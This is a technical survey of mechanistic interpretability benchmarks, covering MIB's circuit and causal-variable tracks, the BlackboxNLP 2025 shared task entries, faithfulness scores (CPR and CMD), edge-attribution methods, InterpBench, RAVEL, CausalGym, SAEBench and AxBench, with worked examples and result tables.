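Every prompt comes with one fixed counterfactual input, so teams can't choose a more convenient one. IOI has 10,000 training prompts and 1,000 in each of two test sets, while MCQA has 110 training prompts and 50 in each test set (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). One test set is public, and the other is private. Researchers can use the private set only by uploading their circuits to the leaderboard, at most twice a week under the rules in BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025). The private IOI prompts contain names and objects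 that don't appear in the public data, so a circuit that works only for familiar names would score lower on them.

### Faithfulness and the two scores built from it

MIB's faithfulness ratio places a circuit between the full model and a network with nothing left intact:

$$F(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for the counterfactual input. $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model, $\mathcal{C}$ is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by counterfactual activations, and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with every edge replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 2.5 for the circuit and −2 for the empty circuit, the circuit's faithfulness is $(2.5 + 2)/(4 + 2) = 0.75$. The empty circuit's $m$ is negative because counterfactual activations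 give the counterfactual answer the higher logit. A circuit that gives both answers equal logits would therefore score 0.33.

Most circuit-finding methods produce a ranking of edges and leave open how many to keep. If everybody chose their own cut-off, the choice could decide the winner, so MIB measures faithfulness at nine sizes: 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the edges. The full model is the tenth point, with a faithfulness of 1 by definition. Two scores summarise the resulting curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and the circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between it and the line at 1. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) computes both areas by joining neighbouring points with straight lines. With $F_j$ for the faithfulness at the $j$-th size and $w_j$ for the gap between that size and the next, as a share of all edges, this gives

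$$\mathrm{CPR} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j\,\big(F_{j+1} + F_j\big), \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{9} w_j\,\big(|F_{j+1} - 1| + |F_j - 1|\big).$$

High CPR is good, and so is low CMD. A made-up example with only four sizes shows how they differ.

| Share of edges kept | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, method A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Faithfulness, method B | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

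Adding up the three intervals gives method A a CPR of 0.075 + 0.285 + 0.5 = 0.86 and a CMD of 0.025 + 0.015 + 0 = 0.04. Method B gets a CPR of 0.17 + 0.54 + 0.65 = 1.36 and a CMD of 0.07 + 0.24 + 0.15 = 0.46. B scores better on CPR but much worse on CMD because its circuits favor the right answer more strongly than the full model does. This happens in real networks when a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers in GPT-2 small.

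Arad and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that make a model perform well, and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour. CMD is therefore the better guide to an explanation's quality.

A method's two leaderboard scores may come from different circuits. A set of circuits with a CPR of 1.85 has an average faithfulness 0.85 above the ideal, so its CMD must be at least about 0.85. Yet the best-known method in MIB scores 1.85 on CPR and 0.03 on CMD for the same model and task. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that MIB's code ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR and by their absolute scores for CMD. Edges that hurt performance therefore come last in the CPR ranking but can come near the top in the CMD ranking.

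MIB's two scores mostly measure large circuits, which few people would call explanations, because they integrate over nine circuit sizes whose spacing gives large circuits more weight. The circuit with 50% of the edges carries 40% of the weight in both scores, while the six circuits with 5% or less together carry about 7%. The published IOI circuit contains about 3% of GPT-2 small's edges. A method that found a perfect circuit of that size would score less than a tenth of a point higher than a method that found nothing until 10%.

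The same arithmetic explains the random baseline's scores. Circuits with zero faithfulness at all nine sizes still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, purely because of the last interval. A random ranking of GPT-2 small's edges gets exactly these scores.

### How the methods rank edges

Exact edge patching replaces the activation on one edge with its counterfactual value, runs the rest of the network, and records the change in $m$. It needs a separate run for each edge, so even GPT-2 small requires tens of thousands of runs.

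Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all these effects together from a gradient. If an edge carries $z$ on the original input and $z'$ on the counterfactual one, its score is

$$(z' - z)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial z}.$$

This assumes that $m$ changes along a straight line between the two values. Take $m = \max(0, z - 1)$ with $z = 0$ and $z' = 3$. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so EAP assigns the edge no importance. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points from $z$ to $z'$. At 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0 the slopes are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, so the average is 0.8 and the estimate is $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. One version of EAP-IG moves the input embeddings from one prompt towards the other, and another moves activations inside the network.

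Learned-mask methods attach a number between 0 and 1 to every edge and mix the original and replacement activations in that proportion. Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers to preserve the output while pushing most of them to 0. MIB includes one such method, uniform gradient sampling (UGS). Information flow routes (IFR) is a method that involves no intervention. It scores each edge by the sending component's share of the receiving component's input, so the scores of all edges into one component add up to 1.

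Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, and Arad and colleagues list these MIB results:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen, MCQA: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 2.30 | 0.02 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.85 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.08 |
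| EAP-IG, activations | 1.82 | 0.03 | 1.63 | 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Learned mask (UGS) | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.17 | 0.20 |
| IFR | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

EAP and EAP-IG are meant only to approximate exact patching with less compute, and exact patching does score best on GPT-2 small. Surprisingly, EAP-IG clearly beats it on both tasks on Qwen, where even plain EAP has a much lower CMD than exact patching.

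A likely reason is that exact patching measures each edge while all the others still work. Suppose either of two edges is enough to produce the right answer. Replacing one changes nothing because the other still produces it, so both edges score 0 and the circuit may include neither. The input version of EAP-IG shifts the whole prompt gradually, which weakens both edges together and gives both some credit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. Its method, JuntaLearner, accounts for interactions between components. By the paper's own summary measure, it produced better faithfulness curves across MIB's twelve combinations than exact patching of one node at a time.

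No method in the table does best on every task, and the ranking changes again on larger models. On Llama, the input version of EAP-IG has a CMD of 0.01 for IOI and 0.00 for arithmetic, so there is almost nothing left to improve. On the challenge part of ARC, its CMD is 0.22, and plain EAP does better with 0.18. Plain EAP also does better on Llama's multiple-choice task, with 0.09 compared to 0.14.

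### The circuit track of BlackboxNLP 2025

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the interpretability of language models, used MIB for its 2025 shared task. Three teams entered the circuit track. Two worked on how to score edges, and the third worked mainly on how to select edges after scoring.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, combined existing methods into ensembles. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG scores as the starting values of a learned mask and refines them over 1,000 training steps. Mask values are never negative, so the researchers took the sign of each edge from either the original EAP-IG score or a gradient. A hybrid ensemble averages the sequential ensemble's scores with the three sets used in the parallel ensemble.

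Nikankin and colleagues kept the EAP-IG scores but changed the method for selecting edges. They recomputed the scores on ten random resamples of the training data. The sign of the score changed between samples for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on IOI and 6.5% in Qwen on MCQA. One of their techniques therefore drops edges whose confidence interval is not clearly on one side of a threshold. Another reserves a fixed share of the circuit for edges with positive scores and fills the rest with the edges that have the largest absolute scores.

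Nikankin and colleagues also replaced MIB's selection algorithm, which works backwards from the output and adds the best available edge at each step. They used integer linear programming instead, which finds the connected set of edges with the highest total score. It was much better at maximising that total, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. They conclude that the edge scores are the weak point, since a better search for high-scoring edges doesn't help much if the scores are wrong.

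Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output. Patching an edge changes what its receiving component sends to every later component, so an edge's score mixes the effects of many routes. Their method, IPE, calculates the change in the output of a path's first component, passes only that change to the next component, and repeats this until it reaches the logits. To avoid testing every path, it starts at the output and extends a path backwards only while the path's effect stays above a threshold. On GPT-2 small, IPE recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues but only 47.6% of the edges. MIB accepts scores for edges and nodes but not paths, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all paths that use it.

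These are the scores on the private test set for the three combinations that all three teams entered:

| Entry | GPT-2, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen, IOI: CPR | CMD | Qwen, MCQA: CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG baseline | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.73 | 0.01 | 1.15 | 0.05 |
| Sequential ensemble | 2.37 | 0.03 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 1.16 | 0.07 |
| Parallel ensemble | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
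| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 | 1.19 | 0.04 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.08 |
| Path scoring, counterfactual | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.54 |

The hybrid ensemble raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83. Most of that increase comes from GPT-2 small, where the baseline circuits already outperformed the model and the hybrid circuits outperform it by more. Average CMD stayed at 0.03, so the hybrid explains these models only as well as the baseline does.

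The edge selection entry ties with or trails the baseline in all six columns. Arad and colleagues nevertheless describe its CMD scores as especially strong. Their tables seem to support this because they compare entries scored on the private test set with the EAP-IG figures that Mondorf and colleagues list for the public set (0.03, 0.02 and 0.08 for CMD). On the public set, Nikankin and colleagues compared their circuits with their own run of the baseline and improved CMD in four of six combinations, by at most 0.003.

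Path scoring did well on GPT-2 small but barely beat a random ranking on Qwen. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search stopped with too few edges on Qwen because the model's extra layers create many more paths.

Differences of a few hundredths mean little here, especially for MCQA, which has only 50 test questions. The sequential and parallel ensembles both had a CPR of 0.99 on the public MCQA questions, but 1.16 and 0.79 respectively on the private ones. Baselines also vary between research groups. Mueller and colleagues report a CPR of 1.85 for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, while Nikankin and colleagues measured 2.49 on the same public test set. For Gemma, the figures are 3.20 and 5.62. Mondorf and colleagues also couldn't reproduce the published baselines exactly, and they warn readers about their own public scores for that reason.

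Teams could choose which models and tasks to submit for, and coverage was uneven. Mondorf and colleagues and Brunello and colleagues covered the three combinations in the table, where the baseline's CMD was already 0.05 or lower. Nikankin and colleagues covered every combination except ARC on Llama. Their entry had a CMD of 0.45 on Llama's MCQA task, about three times the baseline's 0.14. Nobody entered the challenge part of ARC, where the baselines have the most room for improvement. Arad and colleagues mention memory, running time and access to processors before the deadline as possible reasons for the gaps. They did not measure how much computation each method needs, so a small gain might require a hundred times more.

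### MIB scores in 2026

Researchers still use MIB's prompts and scores to test new methods, though often outside the private leaderboard. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, an attribution method that takes its gradients from a simplified replacement of the model. RelP had the best CMD on three of the five Llama tasks and the second best on the other two. The researchers ran RelP with three random seeds but copied the other methods' scores from Mueller and colleagues, which is risky because other teams have struggled to reproduce those scores. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports CPR and CMD comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG in four model families. It uses MIB's prompts for IOI and MCQA and new prompts for a third task.

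*Slaying the Hydra* has the clearest real example of CPR and CMD giving opposite rankings. It compares JuntaLearner with MAttr, a method whose circuits were already public, on MIB's public test sets. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits scored above the full model. Converted to averages over the twelve combinations, CMD was about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr, which is worse than the 0.75 or so for a random ranking of edges. The comparison with random edges is rough because these circuits consist of whole heads and MLP blocks, but a method can evidently win on CPR with circuits that describe the model very poorly.

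Another problem with averaging over prompts is that a circuit could match the model's average preference for the right answer without reproducing any of its mistakes. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that Llama gets 211 of the 1,119 training questions in the challenge part of ARC wrong, and the usual procedure computes one circuit from all 1,119. The paper therefore divides the test questions into those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong.

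*CircuitKIT* (2026) introduces a software library with a common file format for circuits, so that one evaluation can process the output of many discovery methods. The library separately reports how well a circuit recovers the behaviour, how much it overlaps with other circuits and how useful it is in an application. In the paper's experiments, these measures did not always agree.

### Networks with a known circuit

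None of these scores measures whether a method found the right edges, because nobody knows the right edges in GPT-2 small or Llama. Networks compiled with Tracr have known circuits, but most of their weights and activations are zero, and a method that works on them may fail on an ordinary network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore contains 86 transformers trained by gradient descent to implement known circuits. Eighty-five of the circuits come from Tracr programs, and the other is a simplified, three-head version of the IOI circuit.

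The training has three goals. The network must give the right output. It must still agree with the program after the experimenter performs an interchange intervention on a program step and the matching part of the network. Its output must also stay the same when the experimenter replaces the activations of a component outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues added the third goal because training on only the first two produced networks in which supposedly unused components still affected the output. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until each one passed all these tests every time on validation data.

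To check that its networks are realistic, InterpBench ablated the nodes that ACDC rejected at different thresholds and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss in normally trained networks. For 11 tasks, the InterpBench networks resembled the normally trained ones more closely than the compiled networks did. The InterpBench networks are still small, and each performs one task.

When the true circuit is known, researchers can score a method's ranking of edges by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it. If the ranking runs circuit, other, circuit, other, other, five of the six circuit-other pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average. On the 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC clearly beat the node version of Subnetwork Probing ($p \approx 0.0004$). Conmy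 and colleagues had not been able to settle which of the two was better. EAP-IG came close to ACDC, and plain EAP did poorly.

MIB also reports AUROC on InterpBench, and the order there differs from the order on real models:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 |
| EAP, average activations as replacement | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 |
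| Random ranking | 0.44 |

The input version of EAP-IG is the strongest baseline overall on real models, but it comes last on InterpBench, excluding the random ranking. However, the random ranking scored 0.06 below chance, so gaps of that size between methods may be noise. None of the shared-task entries has an InterpBench score.

More networks would help, but they are hard to make. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more programs but kept only eight of the resulting networks, because the other 22 did not reproduce their programs well enough. According to the paper, there is also no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer.

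### Counterfactuals on both sides of the test

Critics can object that MIB's scoring is circular. The leading methods find edges by replacing activations with counterfactual ones, and MIB scores circuits with the same replacement, so the scoring may favour these methods regardless of how the network actually works.

Brunello and colleagues tested two versions of path scoring, one that removes a path's contribution and one that replaces it with the counterfactual contribution. On GPT-2 small, removal had a CPR of 0.72 and replacement had a CPR of 2.24. They had expected this gap because MIB's scoring uses counterfactuals. On Qwen, the two versions scored about the same. EAP shows a similar gap on GPT-2 small, with a CMD of 0.29 when it uses average activations and 0.03 when it uses counterfactual ones.

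A discovery method can use the same replacement as the benchmark and still score poorly. Exact patching, for example, uses MIB's own counterfactuals but has a CMD of 0.49 for Qwen on the IOI task. This can happen because a discovery method estimates each edge's effect separately on the training prompts, while the benchmark removes thousands of edges together on new prompts.

There is also a good reason to use the same replacement for finding a circuit and for scoring it. The counterfactual input determines what the circuit explains, which is why the network responds to one prompt and not to the other. Miller and colleagues recovered the circuits of their compiled transformers perfectly only when the two replacements matched. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites related results for IOI, where each combination of replacement and metric found a different part of the known set of heads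 and none found all of it. On this view, a method that uses average activations scores worse on MIB because its circuits explain something different.

That defence justifies comparing methods that share MIB's counterfactuals, but not concluding that counterfactual methods find truer circuits than methods based on averages. InterpBench is a better test of that conclusion, and on it EAP scores slightly higher with average activations (0.78) than with counterfactual ones (0.73). The InterpBench networks were trained with interchange interventions, which should have helped the counterfactual version if it helped either. The organisers of the shared task scored all entries with counterfactual activations only. Scoring every submitted circuit again with average activations would show how much of each method's lead depends on using the same type of activations as the scoring.

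## How do existing benchmarks score features and causal variables?

MIB has a second track for claims about what a component represents, such as the claim that a certain vector holds the position of the right answer. Circuit scores don't test these claims. Several other benchmarks score features in narrower ways.

### What a submission contains

In MIB's variable track, Mueller and colleagues supply the high-level algorithm, the causal variable, and pairs of base and counterfactual inputs. Competing teams supply the alignment map. They choose a layer and token position, upload a function that rewrites the activation vector there in new coordinates, along with its inverse, and list the coordinates they believe hold the variable. If the token position varies with the input, for example because some questions are longer, the team adds a script that finds it. The organisers then swap the values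 of the listed coordinates between runs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

The algorithm for the multiple-choice tasks has two variables, the position of the right answer in the list and the letter printed beside it. Suppose the right answer comes fourth in the base question, beside the letter D, and first in the counterfactual question, beside the letter Q. If the swapped coordinates hold only the position, the model should answer A, the first letter in the base question. If they hold the letter, it should answer Q.

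### How the competing methods choose features

A vector of just two numbers is enough to show how the methods differ. Say the base run gives $b = (3, 1)$ and the counterfactual run gives $c = (1, 5)$. Swapping the full vector gives $(1, 5)$, and swapping only the second raw dimension gives $(3, 5)$. A researcher can also swap the part of the vector that lies along a slanted direction $a$ of length 1:

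$$b + (c \cdot a - b \cdot a)\,a$$

For $a = (0.6, 0.8)$, the base vector's component along $a$ is 2.6 and the counterfactual vector's is 4.6, so the result is $(3, 1) + 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 2.6)$. The component perpendicular to $a$ does not change.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions. It starts with random perpendicular directions and adjusts them by gradient descent until the network's output after a swap matches the high-level model's prediction. The researcher chooses how many directions to learn. Mueller and colleagues used 16 for the answer's position and for the carry, but half the vector's dimensions for the answer letter. Unlike the scores in the circuit track, IIA has no penalty for size.

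The other methods start with a fixed set of coordinates and learn a mask over them, much as the learned-mask methods in the circuit track do for edges. The masks have the same training goal as DAS. Mueller and colleagues trained masks on three kinds of coordinates: the raw dimensions of the vector, its principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), and the features of a sparse autoencoder. They also swapped the full vector as a baseline.

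### MIB's results

The table gives IIA scores in percent for Llama, the largest model. Each is an average over all layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

| Variable | DAS | Mask, raw dimensions | Mask, principal components | Mask, autoencoder | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCQA: position | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| MCQA: letter | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
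| ARC, easy: position | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| ARC, easy: letter | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
| Addition: carry | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |
| City: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| City: language | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |

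DAS has the highest average in every row, and the same is true for Gemma and Qwen, except for the carry in Gemma. The best-layer scores are closer. For the answer letter, masks on raw dimensions score at most a point below DAS on all three models, and on Gemma they score higher, by 99 to 97 on MCQA and 99 to 94 on ARC.

However, a perfect best-layer score for the letter means very little, because the last token's vector at the last layer holds the answer the model is about to give, so swapping the whole vector is bound to work. The position variable is harder, and the best DAS layer outscores the best raw-dimension mask on it by 91 to 73 on Llama and 93 to 84 on Gemma. In Gemma, DAS finds the position in the middle layers, first at the token of the correct letter and then at the final token. That order fits the proposed algorithm, in which the model computes the answer's position before it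 retrieves the letter.

The best-layer score is closer to what a researcher would claim, because an explanation usually places a variable at one location. The average across layers is a better measure of the method, because it rewards separating two variables that share a vector at many layers, but it also includes layers where the variable may not exist.

The table leaves out the baseline needed to interpret the scores for cities. In half of the test pairs, the prompt is about a different attribute from the one being swapped, so the answer should stay the same. Features that have no effect would therefore score at least 50%, so an average of 58% for the country attribute is weak.

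The carry results are worse than they look for a similar reason. Half of the addition pairs are random, and the other half, the carry pairs, don't distinguish the carry from the tens digit of the answer, so features that held only that digit would score around 50% overall. DAS reached 65% in its best layer on Llama. When Mueller and colleagues looked at the two halves separately, they found apparent success in the middle layers on the carry pairs and "total failure" on the random ones.

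Every method scored at chance on Gemma. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's tokenizer, which splits numbers into single digits. They suggest that Gemma may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that no set of directions can capture. The benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities, so a low score might be due to a flaw in the method or to the algorithm the organisers chose.

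For indirect object identification (IOI), Mueller and colleagues predict the logit difference of GPT-2 small and measure the squared error. Their high-level model is

$$0.048 + 2.005\,P + 0.768\,T,$$

where $P$ is normally 1 and becomes −1 if an intervention reverses the subject's position, and $T$ does the same for the subject's identity. They looked for both variables in the outputs of the four S-Inhibition Heads. Lower is better here:

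| Features | Error, position | Error, identity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Mask, raw dimensions | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask, principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads, best assignment | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS and the masks score almost the same for position. For identity, a squared error of 2.08 means a typical error of about 1.4 logits, which is almost as large as the 1.5-logit change that reversing the identity signal should cause. Some of this error would remain even with perfect features, because a formula with two binary inputs can't predict the exact logit difference of every sentence.

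### The variable track of BlackboxNLP 2025

Only one team, Lea Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the variable track of the BlackboxNLP shared task. They submitted two extensions of DAS. One passes the features through a tanh function, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, and the other adds a small MLP before the tanh. Arad and colleagues report these results, again as averages with the best layer in brackets:

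| Variable and model | DAS | With tanh | With MLP and tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| City: continent, Llama | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| City: country, Llama | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| City: language, Llama | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| MCQA: position, Llama | 77 (91) | not entered | 81 (94) |
| MCQA: position, Qwen | 78 (100) | 78 (100) | 81 (100) |
| MCQA: letter, Qwen | 86 (95) | 90 (98) | 89 (98) |
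| Addition: carry, Llama | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |

The gains are large for cities, small for multiple choice, and absent for the carry. The multiple-choice (MCQA) test sets are small, so a difference of three or four points may be noise. Arad and colleagues list a single test set for the city data, while every other task has a public and a private one. It therefore isn't clear whether the largest gains were measured on hidden data.

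Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible function could compute the variable on its own instead of finding it in the network, and they ask for more controls. The warning may not fully apply to these entries, because they state that the MLP is active only during training. If the uploaded function is an ordinary rotation, it has no more freedom at test time than DAS. The simpler version also did about as well as the more flexible one, so flexibility alone probably doesn't explain the gains.

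### Two benchmarks from 2024

MIB's city data come from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier benchmark that covers five types of entity, including 3,552 cities with six attributes each. Its first results were for Llama2-7B. If a researcher takes a good feature for "continent" and replaces its value in a prompt about Paris with its value for Tokyo, the model should continue "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" but still continue "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of intended changes that succeed, the Isolate score is the share of other attributes left intact, and the final score is their average.

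| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DAS, trained on both tests | 60.1 | 65.6 |
| DAS, trained to change the attribute only | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Mask, raw dimensions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Full vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |

An intervention with no effect would score 100% on Isolate and 0% on Cause, provided the model answers every test prompt correctly. Its final score would be 50%, higher than those in the last three rows. Huang and colleagues also found that some pairs of attributes, such as country and language or latitude and longitude, are hard to separate with any of the supervised methods they used. They take this as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge, so a perfect score may be impossible for any method.

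*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) tests grammar instead of facts. Its 29 tasks consist of sentence pairs such as "The author near the senators", which takes "is", and "The authors near the senators", which takes "are". Each method may swap activations between the two sentences along only one direction, and its score is the resulting change in the log odds of the two continuations. If "is" is ten times as likely as "are" before the swap and a tenth as likely after it, the score is $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$.

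DAS scored far higher than the other methods on this measure. On the largest model, Pythia-6.9B, it averaged 9.95, compared with 3.42 for a linear probe and 2.91 for the difference in means, which is the average activation for one class minus the average for the other. Arora and colleagues also trained every method on a control task with arbitrary answers, such as "dog" where the sentence needs "he" and "give" where it needs "she". The network has no mechanism for these answers, so a method that produces them must have learned them in its own training. After subtracting the control result, DAS scored 2.48 and the probe 3.79. The probe scored higher than DAS on every model with at least 160 million parameters.

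MIB kept RAVEL's cities, with three of the six attributes, and extended the comparison to newer models and to steps of an algorithm. Its variable track has no control task like the one in CausalGym, which leaves some doubt about DAS's lead. MIB does test on new inputs and on pairs where the answer should stay the same, which rules out the simplest ways a method could score well without finding the variable.

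### Scoring a whole dictionary, or a concept in words

MIB, RAVEL and CausalGym all start with a known variable. Developers train sparse autoencoders without specifying one, and have usually compared them on two measures that need no labels. The first is sparsity, the number of features active at once. The second is how well the model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original vector.

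Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *SAEBench* that progress on these quantities does not reliably make the features more useful. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven types on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M and scored them on eight measures. One measures how well a single feature detects a labelled concept, and another measures how well a language model can predict which texts activate a feature from a written description of it. A third measures "absorption", where a feature for words starting with S fails to activate on an arbitrary few of them because more specific features activate instead. Another uses a classifier that has learned to rely on gender when predicting a person's profession, and measures how far its accuracy recovers when the researcher sets a few gender features to zero. The suite also includes a version of RAVEL.

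Matryoshka autoencoders are trained so that smaller dictionaries nested inside the full one also work on their own. They did best on five of the eight measures at typical sparsity, and their advantage grew with dictionary size. They did slightly worse than other types on the traditional quantities, so a developer who looked only at those would have rejected them. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods outperform autoencoders on several of the tasks, which they kept so that the suite would cover diverse criteria.

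*CE-Bench* (2025) has the same aim but a simpler method. It scores an autoencoder's features using pairs of contrasting stories and does not use a language model as judge. Its scores have a rank correlation of over 70% with those of SAEBench.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RAVEL and CausalGym, compares autoencoders with other methods. It starts from concepts described in words, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and uses a language model to write texts with and without each concept. There are 500 concepts for each of four locations in two Gemma models. In the detection task, a method has to detect the concept from the model's activations, including in tests with misleading words that have another meaning. In the steering task, a researcher uses the method to change the activations so that the model includes the concept in its answer to an unrelated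 instruction.

A language model gives each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 gives 0. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning, which changes the model's weights. For detection, methods such as the difference in means did best. Autoencoders were "not competitive" on either task. Wu and colleagues' method, ReFT-r1, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples. It was the only method working on activations that came close to prompting and finetuning in steering.

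These benchmarks fix different things in advance, which limits what they can rank:

| Benchmark | What it measures | What it holds fixed | What it cannot compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | changing one attribute of an entity without the others | attributes, prompts, and in the first results a single token position | features with no assigned attribute |
| CausalGym | switching a grammatical choice | one direction per swap, two possible answers | features with several dimensions |
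| MIB, variable track | whether features act like a given causal variable | the algorithm and the input pairs | rival algorithms for the same task |
| SAEBench | eight properties of a feature dictionary | models, layers and range of sparsity | autoencoders with other kinds of explanation |
| AxBench | detecting and producing a concept | concept list, generated texts, judge | explanations of how the model uses the concept |
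| CE-Bench | how features respond to contrasting stories | the story pairs | autoencoders with other kinds of explanation |

None of these benchmarks could rank the 26 heads of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit against the three-step algorithm for the same task. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), the algorithm is part of the test, and a team can only propose where in the model the algorithm's variables are.

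### Are autoencoder features no better than raw dimensions?

Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than the raw dimensions of the vector, and their results support this quite strongly. They applied a mask to both kinds of coordinates in 16 combinations of model and variable, and raw dimensions had the higher average in all 16. In the best layer, raw dimensions scored higher in 13 combinations, and autoencoder features scored higher in the other three by one point each.

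Supervision is a good explanation for DAS's lead over autoencoders. DAS learns its features from examples of the variable it has to find, whereas an autoencoder is trained without reference to that variable. Mueller and colleagues present DAS as an upper reference point for unsupervised methods. Supervision doesn't explain why autoencoder features also scored below raw dimensions, because both got the same type of mask, trained on the same examples.

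The objection has more force against AxBench. Its supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept, while the autoencoders relied on automatically generated descriptions of their features. If a description is wrong, the researcher steers with the wrong feature. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced this step with a supervised procedure for choosing and labelling features. The autoencoders then came close to LoRA, a form of finetuning that trains a small addition to the weights. So a large part of the poor result in AxBench came from choosing features badly, even though the dictionary contained useful ones. But the improved procedure needs labels, and avoiding labels was a main attraction of autoencoders. Finetuning also scored below prompting in the original AxBench results.

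Another reply is that Mueller and colleagues used ready-made autoencoders from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which were not trained for MIB's tasks. For RAVEL, Huang and colleagues trained their own autoencoder on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences per entity type, and it still scored below a mask on raw dimensions. But that comparison was also flawed, because they picked the autoencoder's features with a classifier instead of a mask trained on interventions. The type of autoencoder could matter too, since Gemma Scope and Llama Scope use older designs than the Matryoshka type, which did best on SAEBench's version of RAVEL. Testing a Matryoshka autoencoder on MIB's variable track would be fairer.

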